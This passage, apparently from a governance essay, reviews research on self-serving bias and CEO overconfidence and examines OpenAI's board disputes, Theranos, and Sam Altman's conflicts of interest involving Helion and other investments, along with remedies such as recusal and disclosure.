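The group then varied when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their estimates, according to lecture notes by Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Twenty-eight percent of the pairs who knew their side first failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned it later. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from people evaluating information selectively. Directors who join a board because they believe in its project resemble the students who knew their side first.

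Bargainers might exaggerate on purpose. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to rule this out in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They had 112 people negotiate the sale of a company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Each adviser gave a public report and then a private valuation that only the experimenters saw. Advisers earned a bonus if their private valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million estimate from a panel of eight finance and accounting professors.

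The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but they estimated that it had pushed the two groups only about $1 million apart, when the actual gap was $7.8 million.

Some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some depended on a reward that their buyer or seller could give or withhold. The form of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. With only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that financial incentives are harmless. But it suggests that a flat fee will not make a director neutral. In a further experiment, everyone received a flat fee and some advisers never met the person they were advising.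 The sellers' advisers still gave private valuations $5.2 million higher than the buyers' advisers did. While 57 percent of all the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, only 25 percent were.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five doubtful pieces of accounting after being told that either the company or an outside investor had hired them. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. The difference is modest, but it came from just a line in the instructions about an imaginary client.

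Kaplan and Ruffle argue in *The Self‐serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality* that most earlier experiments mixed the bias up with strategic behaviour, and they found very little of it when they separated the two. Their experiment measured people's beliefs about how rational others are, which is quite different from valuing a company or a legal claim. The private valuations also answer much of the objection about strategic behaviour, though a person who has just argued for a high price in public may want to appear consistent even to an experimenter. None of these experiments involved a director, a founder or a decision that could hurt bystanders. They make it likely that an honest director's judgement will drift towards the side they are on, but they don't show how far.

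### Overconfident chief executives

In *Behavioral CEOs*, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2015) measure chief executives' confidence by how long they hold their stock options. These options usually last ten years and vest fully within about four. Since an executive's job and much of their wealth already depend on one company, a cautious person would normally exercise some options early and invest the proceeds elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate class as overconfident any chief executive who ever kept a vested option into its final year even though the share price was at least 40 percent above the exercise price at the start of that year. About 40 percent of chief executives in their newer data met this test, compared with about 20 percent in data for 1980 to the mid-1990s.

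Overconfident chief executives think investors undervalue their company, so they dislike issuing shares or borrowing on the terms investors offer. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found that investment rose and fell more closely with available cash at companies run by such executives. On this account, they overinvest when cash is plentiful and cut back when they would have to raise it. A shortage of cash can therefore restrain an overconfident chief executive when the board does not, but leading AI developers have had little trouble raising money.

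Chief executives could also keep their options for a long time because of tax, good inside information or company rules against selling. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the measure against four-hour interviews by a consulting firm, typically held before the candidates became chief executives. Those who later held on to their options had scored lower on listening, analytical skill and openness to criticism. This fits the usual picture of overconfidence, and openness to criticism is the quality a board most needs in a founder. But only 67 people in the sample went on to run public companies, and nine of them held their options that long.

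There is a good case that overconfident chief executives help companies innovate. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) studied American companies from 1993 to 2003, measuring confidence by chief executives' stock options and press coverage. Companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation. They also obtained more patents, and those patents were cited more often, even after allowing for research spending. The advantage in patents appeared only in innovative industries. In a 2010 draft, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh also reported that these companies' share prices were more volatile but their sales and profitability were no lower. Guo, Huang and Lu similarly found that large American companies whose boards included more overconfident chief executives from other companies did more research and innovated more.

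These are correlations, perhaps because bold people seek out companies with good prospects. Hirshleifer and colleagues got similar results after dropping managers who had only recently arrived, which makes that explanation less likely. The two bodies of research are compatible. Malmendier and Tate found in 2008 that stock markets react worse to acquisitions announced by overconfident chief executives. Someone who overrates their ability to run other people's businesses may still be right to back an invention that others consider too risky.

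Shareholders might therefore reasonably want an overconfident founder at an AI company. But option holdings measure how someone feels about the share price, and patent counts measure inventions. None of these researchers counted injuries to outsiders, so a board can't use the evidence that such founders innovate more to assess how well they judge a product's dangers.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

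When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Helen Toner, one of the four who removed him, gave details in a podcast the following May. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), she said Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that she and other directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said several executives had told the board they could not trust him, and that a board can't function if it doubts the person it mainly relies on for information about the company.

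Toner also accused Altman of giving directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two incidents. In the first, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. In the second, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a long board meeting, but an employee stopped a director who was leaving and asked whether the directors knew about it.

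Altman said days after the podcast that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the firing, defended him in *The Economist*. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which rejected the idea that safety concerns had made it necessary to replace him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that in May 2026 Musk's lawyers asked Altman in court about criticism from Toner and other former colleagues. He answered that he considered himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

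Taylor and Summers have a point about ChatGPT, since managers who saw it as a small trial of an existing model would have had no obvious reason to call a board meeting. But this defence explains why the board was not told, so it doesn't contradict Toner's account. It also shows how much a board's knowledge depends on what managers consider important. The product they treated as a trial had more than 100 million users within two months. The safety approvals are more serious because the directors had asked about a specific safeguard and, on Hagey's account, got a wrong answer. WilmerHale's conclusion doesn't settle that question either, since it concerns the reasons for the firing.

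### The Theranos board

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion, and its directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, two former senators and two retired military commanders. None of the directors specialised in laboratory testing, though one of the senators had been a heart surgeon and another director had run the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

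John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) describes how earlier Theranos directors had chances to challenge Elizabeth Holmes. Avie Tevanian, a former Apple executive, kept asking about delays and missing documents until the chairman suggested he resign, which he did in 2007. In 2008 two senior employees warned the board that Holmes's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in about two hours and then got rid of the employees. At the end of 2013 she gave her own shares 100 votes each, which left her with more than 99 percent of the votes. George Shultz, a director, later testified that the board never took votes because there was no point.

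Shultz's grandson Tyler worked in the Theranos laboratory and told his grandfather in 2014 that the devices were unreliable and that the company was misrepresenting its quality checks. Shultz believed Holmes. The company's own device could perform only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests Theranos sold, and the company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. James Mattis, a retired general and former Theranos director, testified at Holmes's trial that he had not known how much the company relied on those machines. Theranos eventually cancelled two years of results from its device, and patients and doctors may have relied on those results. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

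Theranos is an extreme case because it involved fraud, and directors who are lied to have some excuse. But they could easily have tested Holmes's claim without uncovering the fraud, by asking an outside laboratory to run the same blood samples and compare the results. It is much harder to test an AI company's claim that a model is safe enough to release.

### Forcing the question before a vote

A board can use several procedures to raise the questions a confident founder leaves out. Most take little effort, so a founder who resists them should explain why.

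The oldest way for a board to test a founder's conviction is to assign someone to argue against it. Some weeks before the vote, the chair asks a director or an outside expert to prepare the case for refusing. That person gets the same papers as the managers, a budget and time with the staff. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared groups of business students who used this method with groups who sought agreement. The groups with an opponent made better recommendations, but the others enjoyed the work more and were more willing to stay together, which may be why the method doesn't last. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found that groups came up with more and better ideas when someone really disagreed than when they knew the person had been assigned to disagree.

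James Thomson, who worked in the White House during the Vietnam War, described how opposition can have little effect when everyone expects it. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, an under-secretary of state, to argue against the war, listened politely, felt that they had heard both sides and carried on. A director assigned to argue against a proposal is less likely to be heard and then ignored if the chair picks someone with real doubts and the board has to answer each objection in writing.

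In a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein developed, the chair asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed badly and to spend a few minutes alone writing down why. People then read out their reasons in turn, so nobody is alone in seeming disloyal. Klein cites research in which people who imagined that an event had already happened found 30 percent more reasons for it. In an experiment he and two colleagues published in 2010, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Neither result shows that premortems lead boards to make better decisions.

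The strongest experiment on a similar exercise also uses the motorcycle case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked about half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before bargaining. One of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who made no list. The two sides' guesses at the judge's award differed by about $4,700 in the pairs who made lists and about $21,800 in the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had done nothing, because they thought it affected their opponents but not themselves. A training session on conflicts of interest is therefore a poor substitute for the exercise.

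The effect may not hold outside a classroom. Stark and Milyavsky describe a later study of practising lawyers in real cases, in which researchers could not reproduce it. Those researchers suggested that people with more invested in an outcome are harder to sway. In Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment with 468 law students, listing weaknesses made predictions of the award less biased but did not change which settlement students thought fair. A premortem might likewise improve a founder's forecast without changing the founder's view of how much risk the public should accept.

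The exercise becomes useless when people list only problems the company has already solved, or when the company has already announced a launch date. It can also miss the danger to outsiders, because "the project has failed" suggests disappointing sales. A board should run it twice, the second time assuming that the product sold very well and injured many people.

A board can commit itself before the work starts by setting stopping conditions. The directors write down which results would make them pause or cancel the work, who will measure those results and who can change the list. The reason for doing this early comes from an experiment by Barry Staw (1976), in which some business students chose which division of a company should receive research money and others inherited the choice. When the chosen division then did badly, the students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of the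 next $20 million, while the others gave it about $9 million. Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) found that setting minimum targets in advance reduced people's tendency to keep funding their own failing choices.

Stopping conditions usually fail because someone waives them. In July 1985 NASA put a formal hold on space shuttle launches because hot gas was damaging the seals in the booster rockets. The manager responsible waived the hold for each flight until the seals failed on Challenger in January 1986, killing seven people. Every successful flight had made the next waiver easier to justify. Vague conditions have a similar weakness. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building human-level AI before it does, but OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies. A board can make waivers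 harder to grant by requiring people who did not propose the project to vote on each one separately and give written reasons.

Directors can also talk to technical staff without the founder present. The board can choose whom to see, including people who worked on the tests and people who recently resigned, and ask each what they would want to know before voting. The inquiry into the Challenger accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers who built the boosters had at first advised against launching in such cold weather. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the 2008 crisis than banks where that officer reported to the chief executive, although this may be because better-run banks choose to have that officer report to the board.

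Directors' conversations with engineers lose their value once managers choose which engineers attend and rehearse their answers with them. Even a frank engineer may have joined the company because they shared the founder's conviction, and may own many of its shares, so a board also needs to hear from someone outside the company. Access to engineers also doesn't help a director who has already decided whom to believe, as Theranos shows.

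Minutes are the least demanding of these procedures. The secretary records the options the board considered, the objections, who made them and how each director voted. In many American states, a director who attends a meeting counts as agreeing with its decisions unless they put their dissent on the record, so directors already have a legal reason to speak up. Gaps in the minutes can also count against directors in court. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety.

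The best evidence on recorded dissent comes from China, where stock exchanges have made companies publish independent directors' objections since 2004. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016) found that dissent improved governance mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to it. Private minutes can't produce that reaction unless they come out later, usually in a lawsuit. Because of that risk, company lawyers often reduce a two-hour argument to a line saying that the directors discussed and approved the proposal. To keep the argument on record, each director can write down their vote and the best reason against it before the discussion starts, and the secretary can attach these notes to the minutes.

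## Disclosure and recusal

Directors can't allow for a colleague's bias unless they know about the interest behind it. The usual remedy for an individual conflict is to declare the interest and stay out of the decision. This takes little effort, and it lets a company keep directors and executives who have useful outside ties. But it relies on conflicted people to report themselves, and people can disagree about when a decision begins.

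### How the procedure works

At most large American companies, the legal department sends every director and senior executive an annual questionnaire about their other jobs and board seats, shareholdings, close relatives' interests and any dealings with the company. They also have to report changes between questionnaires. Company lawyers compare the answers with lists of suppliers, customers and proposed deals. They pass any match to the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) or to other directors without a stake.

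The directors who have no interest in the deal decide whether a declared interest matters and what the person who declared it must stay away from. In a full recusal, that person doesn't receive the papers, takes no part in the negotiations, leaves before the discussion and doesn't vote. The remaining directors hear what the interest is, ask whether the company could get better terms elsewhere, and vote. The secretary records who declared what and why the others approved the deal. If the law requires it, the company then discloses the deal publicly.

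Recusal depends on what people disclose and when. Shivon Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020 while working for Elon Musk's companies, and had twins with him in 2021. She testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that they had agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and that she told Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her that it was about to publish (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The board let her stay, which Altman called a close call for him personally, as Lopatto and Field reported from the trial. She left in 2023, around the time Musk started xAI. A disclosure questionnaire would have revealed her work for Musk, which OpenAI had always known about, but not their closer tie.

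Disclosure and recusal do little about an interest that directors have in common. Directors report their shares in the company itself on questionnaires, but companies don't treat those shares as a reason for recusal.

### What companies have to publish

For companies listed in the United States, the main rule is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. A company must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which it takes part and a "related person" has a material interest. For smaller companies, the threshold is 1 percent of their average total assets if that is less than $120,000. Related persons are directors, candidates for the board, executive officers, holders of more than 5 percent of the shares, and their immediate families. The company must name the person and give the dollar value of the transaction and of the person's interest in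 it. It must also describe its policy for reviewing such transactions and identify any that it did not review.

Item 404 makes companies disclose a lot, though it doesn't prohibit anything. Outsiders know about Antonio Gracias's equipment leases to xAI because SpaceX had to list them before it sold shares to the public. But an interest doesn't count under the rule if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, a stake below 10 percent (counting the stakes of all related persons together), or both. This exception matters for people with large portfolios, because a stake that size can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

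Nonprofits use Schedule L of Form 990, a public tax filing, to list business dealings with their directors, officers, key employees, founders and large donors, with those people's families, and with companies in which these insiders together hold more than 35 percent. A nonprofit must report its dealings with one of these parties once payments between them exceed $100,000 in a year, or if a single transaction exceeds the greater of $10,000 and 1 percent of the nonprofit's revenue. Altman's stake of about a third in the fusion company Helion would fall just short of 35 percent on its own, but the test would also count Brockman's interest.

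Schedule L generally covers only the nonprofit's own dealings, and OpenAI signs its commercial contracts through companies below the nonprofit. A nonprofit also reports on its tax return whether it has a written conflict of interest policy and lets the public see it, but the law doesn't require it to do either. OpenAI used to state in its tax returns that any member of the public could review its conflict rules, but it later abandoned that practice.

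A private company has to disclose almost nothing to the public about conflicts of interest. It can keep its conflict policy, its directors' answers, its recusal records and the terms of its related-party transactions confidential. Accounting rules require audited accounts to describe material dealings with related parties, but a private company usually shows its accounts only to investors and lenders. For example, the total OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 became public because someone leaked the accounts.

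### A venture fund in Altman's name

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and Altman once called it a "corporate venture fund". Companies normally own and finance such funds, but Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported, from securities filings, that Altman legally owned this one. The fund had $175 million in commitments from outside investors, including Microsoft, and OpenAI had invested nothing, as NDTV notes. Altman raised the money and chose the investments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024).

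OpenAI told Axios that using Altman's name was the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and that the role would have caused tax problems for any of the others. Both explanations can be true. He also testified that he never received any money from the fund.

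If so, the fund gave him control rather than income, and a questionnaire that asks only about financial interests would miss it. Someone who decides which startups get money gains influence and is owed favours. OpenAI also faced the risk that Altman would keep the fund if he left. Axios asked whether any contract would have prevented this if he had stayed fired in November 2023, and got no answer. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, later said that his failure to tell the board he owned the fund was one reason they stopped trusting him. In March 2024 OpenAI moved control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021.

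### Altman's other investments

That same month, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict of interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, adds that the new board set up an audit committee and that OpenAI never published the details of these safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Altman must declare or what recusal means under the policy.

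OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, also needs such a policy. He runs Sierra, an AI startup, and promised to recuse himself whenever its business might overlap with OpenAI's, according to Robison (2024). Because both companies work in AI, he could have to miss many meetings.

On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the values of his main stakes.

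| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7bn | Agreements on future electricity supply |
| Stripe (payments) | $633m | Processes payments |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258m | Joint work on an AI model for designing proteins |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2m | $10bn computing deal |
| Reddit (social media) | Sold by then | $200m data deal |

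The other four were the software makers Lattice and Software Applications, the device maker Humane and the drug developer Formation Bio.

The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict. The Cerebras contract is the biggest with a published price, but $3.2 million is less than a tenth of 1 percent of Altman's fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion, so a Delaware court would be unlikely to think it swayed him. Reddit is a more serious case. Altman's stake was worth more than $600 million when the company listed in March 2024, and in May Reddit and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would pay to use Reddit's data. Reddit's shares rose about 10 percent the next day, a gain of at least $60 million on a stake of that size. According to Reddit's stock market filing, Altman owned a little under 9 percent of the company, so even if OpenAI had been listed, it might not have had to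 disclose his interest.

Molo said Altman had an obvious conflict in leading the talks with Reddit. According to GeekWire, Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

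A board might reasonably choose that arrangement, especially with a lawsuit looming. But Altman bargained on OpenAI's behalf with a company in which he held more than $600 million. He described approval by other people, a separate safeguard that works less well when the conflicted person has already shaped the terms.

OpenAI has done better on at least one occasion. Although no law required it to, OpenAI disclosed when it announced its purchase of Software Applications in October 2025 that a fund associated with Altman held a passive stake. It also named the two executives who had led the purchase and said that independent board committees had approved it.

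In 2023 Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the trial he acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Tech Brew. In a brief, Altman's lawyers called Molo's questions a parade of unsubstantiated allegations. Such a stake may well be small, but conflict questionnaires ask about indirect holdings because people tend to forget them or think they don't count.

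### The Helion proposal

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Altman first invested about a decade ago, chaired its board from 2015 and put in $375 million in 2021. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal as a good one. In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement that gave it a chance to buy Helion's power in future, but it has not bought any so far.

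Altman later proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a new funding round for Helion, the *Journal* reported. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. The round would have valued it at about $35 billion, compared with the $5.425 billion valuation it announced in January 2025 (Helion, 2025).

A funding round sets a price for existing shares as well as new ones. This round would have raised Helion's valuation about 6.5 times. The stake held by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would have risen from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion before dilution. OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4 percent of the company, while Altman would have gained more than $9 billion on paper, or more than $18 for every dollar OpenAI invested. Other investors were to supply the rest of the $1 billion round, so OpenAI would not have set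 the price alone.

Altman could not have turned all of this into cash. But he has pledged startup shares as security for a line of credit with JPMorgan, so a higher valuation can be useful to him even if he doesn't sell. Unlike an executive with a large stake in OpenAI, he had no direct shareholding there, so he would not directly share its shareholders' losses if the company overpaid.

OpenAI declined to invest. In June 2026 Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money. Thrive Capital, which has close ties to Altman and is a large investor in OpenAI, led the round. The announcement does not list OpenAI or Altman among the investors. A $500 million investment made at a $35 billion valuation would have been worth about $221 million at the June price, so OpenAI avoided a paper loss of almost $280 million. Altman's own stake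 would have risen to about $4.7 billion, assuming he kept all his shares.

OpenAI obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, according to Business Today. Helion's earlier commitments came to 550 megawatts, and each of its reactors should produce about 50 megawatts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. Fifty gigawatts would therefore take about 1,000 reactors, and Helion has no revenue yet. The right to buy may cost OpenAI very little if Helion never builds the reactors. But Helion has cited the contract in talks with investors, who may have paid more for their shares because of it. Helion also set technical records with its latest prototype, so it's hard to say how much the contract contributed to the share price.

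### Altman's defence

Altman responds that he declared his interests and stayed out of the decisions. He testified that he was recused "on both sides" of the 2024 agreement and did not sign it. Helion also says that he recused himself. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported that he left Helion's board in March 2026, and that Helion's chief executive said this would let the two companies explore partnerships. Taylor has supported him, saying Altman has been open with the board about his investments and has followed its policies.

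Some of the best evidence for this defence comes from Zilis, who had more reason to help Musk than Altman. She testified that the board knew about Altman's and Brockman's financial interests in Helion and that neither voted. She still disliked the proposal, which she called "super out of left field" and a big bet on a speculative technology. Disclosure is meant to put directors in this position, knowing about the interest and able to vote against a deal they dislike.

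The deal also had a business rationale. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, few companies offer a new source of it, and Microsoft had signed its own contract with Helion in 2023. Altman began investing in Helion years before OpenAI needed power on this scale, so he did not buy the stake to profit from OpenAI's contracts. Above all, OpenAI turned down the $500 million proposal, which suggests that Altman could not get whatever he wanted for his own companies.

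### What recusal from the vote leaves in place

When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. That leaves out his earlier role, since he brought Helion to OpenAI's board in 2022 and later proposed the investment. Without him, OpenAI might never have considered paying $35 billion prices for a fusion company, and its staff would have spent their time on other suppliers.

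American law is stricter with government officials. A federal official may not take part in a matter that affects their own finances or a spouse's, and the criminal statute counts recommending and advising as taking part. An official who asked an agency to look into a company they partly owned, and vouched for it, would be in serious legal trouble even if someone else signed the contract. An argument against holding executives to this standard is that companies want leaders who spot opportunities and know the people involved. A workable compromise is to let the executive make the introduction once, in writing, and then hand the matter over.

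An executive who stays out of negotiations with one company can still influence negotiations with its competitors. Altman said that a huge percentage of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did this while chairing Helion's board. An executive who wanted Helion to win could demand tougher terms from every other energy supplier, or neglect talks with them, while keeping a promise to stay out of the Helion deal. There is no sign that Altman did this. But to rule it out, OpenAI would have to recuse him from all decisions about which long-term power suppliers to choose, which are a large part of his job.

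If Altman recuses himself, someone else has to run the deal, and most of the candidates work for him. Brockman, his closest colleague, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backs and a percentage of Altman's family fund (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Brockman would therefore gain from some of the same deals and has a personal reason to want Altman's investments to do well.

Employees also know whose project they are assessing. The *Journal* reported that staff who reviewed the Helion proposal doubted its technology would work, but that some avoided the internal Slack channel for discussing it because they feared their comments could end up in court. The *Journal* didn't report how many felt this way. Their reluctance evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from refusing the proposal, but a board that relies on written analysis gets less of it when the best-informed employees avoid writing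 things down.

Some conflicts never come to a board vote. Altman reportedly asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 was among the new investors in Helion's January 2025 round. The fund may have invested because it liked the company, but an investor that wants good terms from OpenAI also has a reason to please its chief executive. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment, so its board had nothing to approve. Altman also approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in 2025 about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the family office, a connection the *Journal* was the first to report. The talks ended before any deal, so even a listed company might never have had to disclose them.

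A board can close most of these gaps if it is willing to displease its chief executive. It can define recusal as staying out of proposals, talks with competing suppliers and requests to outside investors. It can have the employees who assess a conflicted deal report to the audit committee, and let that committee hire its own adviser and have a say in the employees' pay and promotion during the assessment. It can also require the executive to sell the investment that creates the conflict.

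Selling the outside stakes is the cleanest remedy, but it is awkward for someone with stakes in hundreds of startups, many of which have no ready buyers. Boards of listed companies typically restrict top executives' outside investments and pay them in the company's own shares. If OpenAI did this, Altman would have much less reason to favour Helion and much more to favour whatever raised OpenAI's value. He would then share an interest with OpenAI's other shareholders, who would probably be better off, but people outside the company might not be.

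### Congress, the states and the SEC

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about the risk of executives using money given to charity to inflate the value of other companies in which they hold shares. Comer cited the Helion proposal and the employees who avoided the Slack channel. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee, and for all documents since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's conflict of interest policies, with a deadline of 22 May. The letter was a request rather than a subpoena, so OpenAI had no immediate legal obligation to comply.

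Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely when the company went public. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports their argument that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" because the pooled funds they invest in would add OpenAI's shares. They also wanted every conflict of interest and executive transaction put on the public record for investors. The SEC declined to comment. Later that month, the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

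Neither the committee nor the SEC appears to have published any findings by early December 2026. OpenAI filed draft papers for a share sale on 8 June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). If the SEC is doing what the attorneys general asked, outsiders would not know, because its staff review such drafts in private and a company has to make its filing public only 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would be a bad moment to go public with everything happening in AI safety. He also said the company felt no pressure to do so (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

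The delay may affect what the public eventually learns. A company that is going public must list its related-party transactions for its last three full financial years and the current year to date. A filing based on OpenAI's 2026 accounts would go back to January 2024, early enough to include the first Helion agreement. If OpenAI waited another year, the period would start in January 2025. Altman's Helion stake is well above the 10 percent limit for an exception, so OpenAI would have to describe any Helion deal in the period worth more than $120,000.

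### Experiments on disclosure

The case for disclosure assumes that people who learn about an interest will correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. Some students estimated how much money each jar held after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had examined the jars closely. The estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid for their estimators' accuracy, while others were paid more for higher estimates. Half of the advisers paid for high estimates had this incentive disclosed to their estimators.

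Advisers suggested $16.48 on average when they had no conflict, $20.16 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $24.16 when their conflict was disclosed. Disclosure thus raised the advice by $4.00, but estimators discounted it by only about $2.70 more than they did without disclosure, so their final estimates went up. They earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

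Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel that a person who has been warned is responsible for the result. Either could happen in a boardroom. For example, a founder who has declared a stake may feel less guilty about arguing for the deal.

However, the experiment tested disclosure without recusal, because the conflicted advisers kept advising. Its results are therefore a reason to combine the two, and to stop a conflicted executive from pitching the deal as well as from voting on it. The estimators also had almost no information of their own, whereas OpenAI's staff could study Helion's technology and formed their own doubts about it.

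In a later study, Jacob Rose, Anna Rose, Carolyn Strand Norman and Cheri Mazza (2014) asked experienced corporate directors to consider hypothetical cuts to research spending that would help the chief executive earn a bonus. Directors who were friends of the chief executive were more willing to agree to the cuts, and telling shareholders about the friendship made them even more willing.

Disclosure does more good when people can still avoid the conflict. In experiments by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could choose whether to take on a conflicting incentive were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. Having to publish their interests might likewise discourage executives from buying into a likely supplier, though it comes too late for stakes they already own. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people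 receiving the advice could also pay to have a biased adviser punished.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser corrupt. A director whose chief executive has just declared a $1.7 billion stake in a supplier may feel the same pressure to vote yes. In the study, the pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. A board can copy all three conditions by having its lawyer announce the interest, voting on paper after the executive has left, and waiting a few days before the result becomes final.

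## Approval by independent directors and review by courts

Having a conflicted executive step aside helps only if the other directors are willing to disappoint that person, who may be a friend or the main source of their wealth. Stock exchanges and courts each have a test of directors' independence. If the directors fail the courts' test, a shareholder can sometimes get a judge to examine the deal itself.

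### Nasdaq's test and the courts' test

Nasdaq, where both Tesla and SpaceX list their shares, mainly uses a checklist to determine whether a director is independent. A director isn't independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them or a close relative more than $120,000 in any 12 months for something other than board service. Directors also fail if they help run a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. The board must then decide whether the director has any other tie that would interfere with their judgement, so directors assess their own colleagues. Nasdaq doesn't treat owning shares as a problem, however large the holding.

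Courts assess independence one director and one decision at a time, and Delaware judges have taken friendship and gratitude into account. In the lawsuit over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, the state's Supreme Court doubted that one director could be impartial about the family that ran the company. The family had hired him, eventually promoted him to chief financial officer, and led a fundraising drive for a college building that bears his name. In a 2016 case about the games company Zynga, the court thought it significant that a director co-owned a private plane with the controlling shareholder. But in 2004 it refused to infer bias merely because a director of Martha Stewart's company was her friend and moved in the same social circle.

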